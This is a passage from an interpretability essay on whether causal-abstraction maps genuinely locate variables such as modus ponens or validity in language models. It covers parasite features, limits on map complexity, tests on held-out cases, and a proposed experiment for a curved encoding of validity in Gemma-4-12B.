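Algorithms A and B give different results only for a swap between the two fallacies. Under A, the combined argument affirms the antecedent, so it counts as modus ponens. Under B, the result is not modus ponens, because neither fallacy is. If the map φ is restricted, the model's behavior on this swap can be evidence about whether it has a variable for modus ponens. If φ is unrestricted, then by the theorem one map makes the model behave like A and another makes it behave like B. A researcher who tried only B would report a perfect match and conclude that the model represents modus ponens.

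### Limits on the map

The simplest response is to go back to linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this is not entirely safe either. They allowed a rotation followed by a linear map that can stretch and mix just two coordinates. With this map, they found a feature in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by which the subject's gender determines the verb's number, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", a rule that no competent model of English follows.

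The map had combined two unrelated directions, one that separates sentences about men from those about women and one that makes plural verbs more likely. A swap converts the difference along the first into a shift along the second. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if the two groups lie far enough apart along the first direction, relative to their spread and to the shift required. Rotations can also create one, under stricter conditions.

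A variable found by a non-linear map can look plausible even if the model barely uses it. For example, a model that adds 27 and 64 might plausibly have a variable for carrying the one. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations could not locate this variable, but the slightly more flexible map could. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model barely needed them, but the test alone is not conclusive because models can partly compensate for missing components. The researchers could also use the same carry direction to shift sums by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

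For logic, a similar map could link a direction for "this text mentions a wedding" to the direction that makes a model answer "valid". This objection applies less to the logic subspace of Kean and Boix-Adsera, because removing that subspace reduced the models' performance to chance.

Limiting how much a map can stretch distances would rule out some parasites. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using only linear maps whose norm is at most 1, both from activations to variables and back. If swaps had to obey this limit, they could never move an activation further than the distance between the base and the source, so a parasite that has to turn a small difference into a large push would fail. But rotations obey the limit too, so some parasites would still work. The definition also excludes curved maps, so it cannot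 help find a curved encoding.

Judging maps by swap accuracy alone favours flexible ones. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on a benchmark for locating variables in language models, in which one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The benchmark tests maps on hidden data, which for one task includes names absent from the public data. This guards against memorising names, but the idea of looking for a carry variable also came from this benchmark, and in that search extra flexibility produced a parasite. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network a variable lies.

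Another option is to penalize complexity. Researchers have proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or counting the information needed to describe the probe. One could do the same for φ and, at each level of complexity, subtract the swap accuracy on a random network from that on the trained network. In the experiment with names, the difference would be close to zero for the eight-layer map and large for any simple map that works only after training. But nobody knows how much complexity to allow a real encoding, and a penalty strict enough to reject lookup tables may also reject a genuine but intricate encoding.

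### Testing the map on new cases

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but still defend causal abstraction. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, but deny that all of these matches are explanatory. A good explanation has to predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she has a general notion of sameness, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Similarly, a variable for modus ponens should still work when the argument is about flugels.

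Two results support this test. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that their non-linear map failed on names it had not been trained on. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear maps help to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

The test of generalisation has to use cases of a new kind. The maps of Sutter, Minder and colleagues did work on unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split into training and test data would not have revealed the problem. Generalisation also shows only that a map hasn't memorised its training cases, and the map may still be doing the computation itself. A map that applies (a + s)² will work on every name and subject in any network that stores a and s, whether or not the network ever combines them. Passing the test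 is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model represents validity.

### When a linear search finds nothing

Researchers who avoid these problems by using only linear tools can make the opposite mistake and report that a feature is absent when its encoding is curved. Using several linear tools doesn't help much because, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out, principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and rotation-based alignment search all compute a feature by projecting an activation onto a line. If all three fail to find modus ponens, that is closer to one negative result than to three.

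However, alignment search with rotations can detect more than a linear probe. If valid arguments lie at 0 along some direction and fallacies at −1 or 1, no single threshold can separate them, but replacing one argument's coordinate with another's still transfers the verdict. The search fails when the direction also carries something else, for example when the sign of the coordinate records whether the consequent contains "not" and its size records validity.

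| Argument | Consequent without "not" | Consequent with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | −1 |
| Invalid | 3 | −3 |

Swapping 3 for −1 changes both facts, but under the algorithm only validity should change. A map that splits the number into its sign and size can swap each fact separately. This map is non-linear and very simple, and it is correct in this example. The layered code that Csordás and colleagues found in recurrent networks is a real case of the same kind.

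Llama 3.1 8B may encode the carry in addition non-linearly. It solves over 99 per cent of the sums, yet no rotation isolates the carry. Sutter, Yao and colleagues stress that finding a parasite does not rule out a non-linear encoding. The model may instead add without a carry variable, for example by combining angles, as the helical representation of numbers suggests.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. Almost all the searches they cite used linear maps, which could not have found one, so the absence of examples is weak evidence that encodings are linear. So far, the best way to avoid both missing non-linear representations and finding ones that aren't there has been to propose a specific shape with few adjustable parameters, as researchers did with the circles for weekdays.

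### An experiment that could show a non-linear encoding

Gemma-4-12B is a good place to look, because its one-dimensional logic subspace works three layers before linear probes can read validity almost perfectly. A test for a curved encoding of validity in layers 21 to 23 could have five parts, all fixed in advance:

1. State the shape. For example, along one direction u, valid arguments lie near zero and invalid ones further away on both sides, and the sign records whether the consequent contains "not". The direction must be perpendicular to those for a and s. Otherwise a − s would fit, because it is 0 for the valid forms and ±2 for the fallacies even if the model has not combined the two facts. A probe of this shape has about as many adjustable numbers as a linear one.
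2. Intervene on the size alone. If the base has coordinate z and the source z′, replace z by sign(z)·|z′|. The verdict should follow the source. The model's answers to other questions, such as whether the second premise concerns the antecedent, should stay the same. Then set |z| to its average for all texts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model needs this encoding.
3. Hold out argument forms. Fit u on the four conditional forms, and test it on arguments such as "Mary or Sue or both were there. Mary was not there. So Sue was there" and the fallacy that concludes from Mary's presence that Sue was absent.
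4. Repeat the whole search on copies of the model with random weights and with shuffled weights. Success there would mean that the search supplies the answer.
5. Try the alternatives. A linear map should fail at the same layer under every reasonable choice of labels. The curved map should fail on an absurd algorithm, such as one that calls an argument valid if it mentions a wedding.

Each part rules out a different explanation. The perpendicular direction and the unrelated questions check whether the model stores a and s and combines them later. The random networks detect a map that does the computation itself, and the removal test and the absurd algorithm detect parasites. A failure on the "or" arguments is harder to interpret, because the model may encode validity separately for conditionals.

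Because u must be perpendicular to a and s, the experiment would miss an encoding that shares a direction with either. A negative result would rule out only the shape tested. Researchers could test a few others, such as a circle or a layered code, but each new shape makes an accidental success more likely, so they would have to run the same tests on the random networks.

A positive result would show a non-linear encoding of validity, a property that modus ponens shares with modus tollens. To support a claim about modus ponens itself, the experiment would have to use the variable "is modus ponens", as in algorithm B, and swaps between the two fallacies would have to leave the verdict at "invalid". The held-out cases would then be other ways of stating the same conditional, such as "Mary was there only if Sue was".
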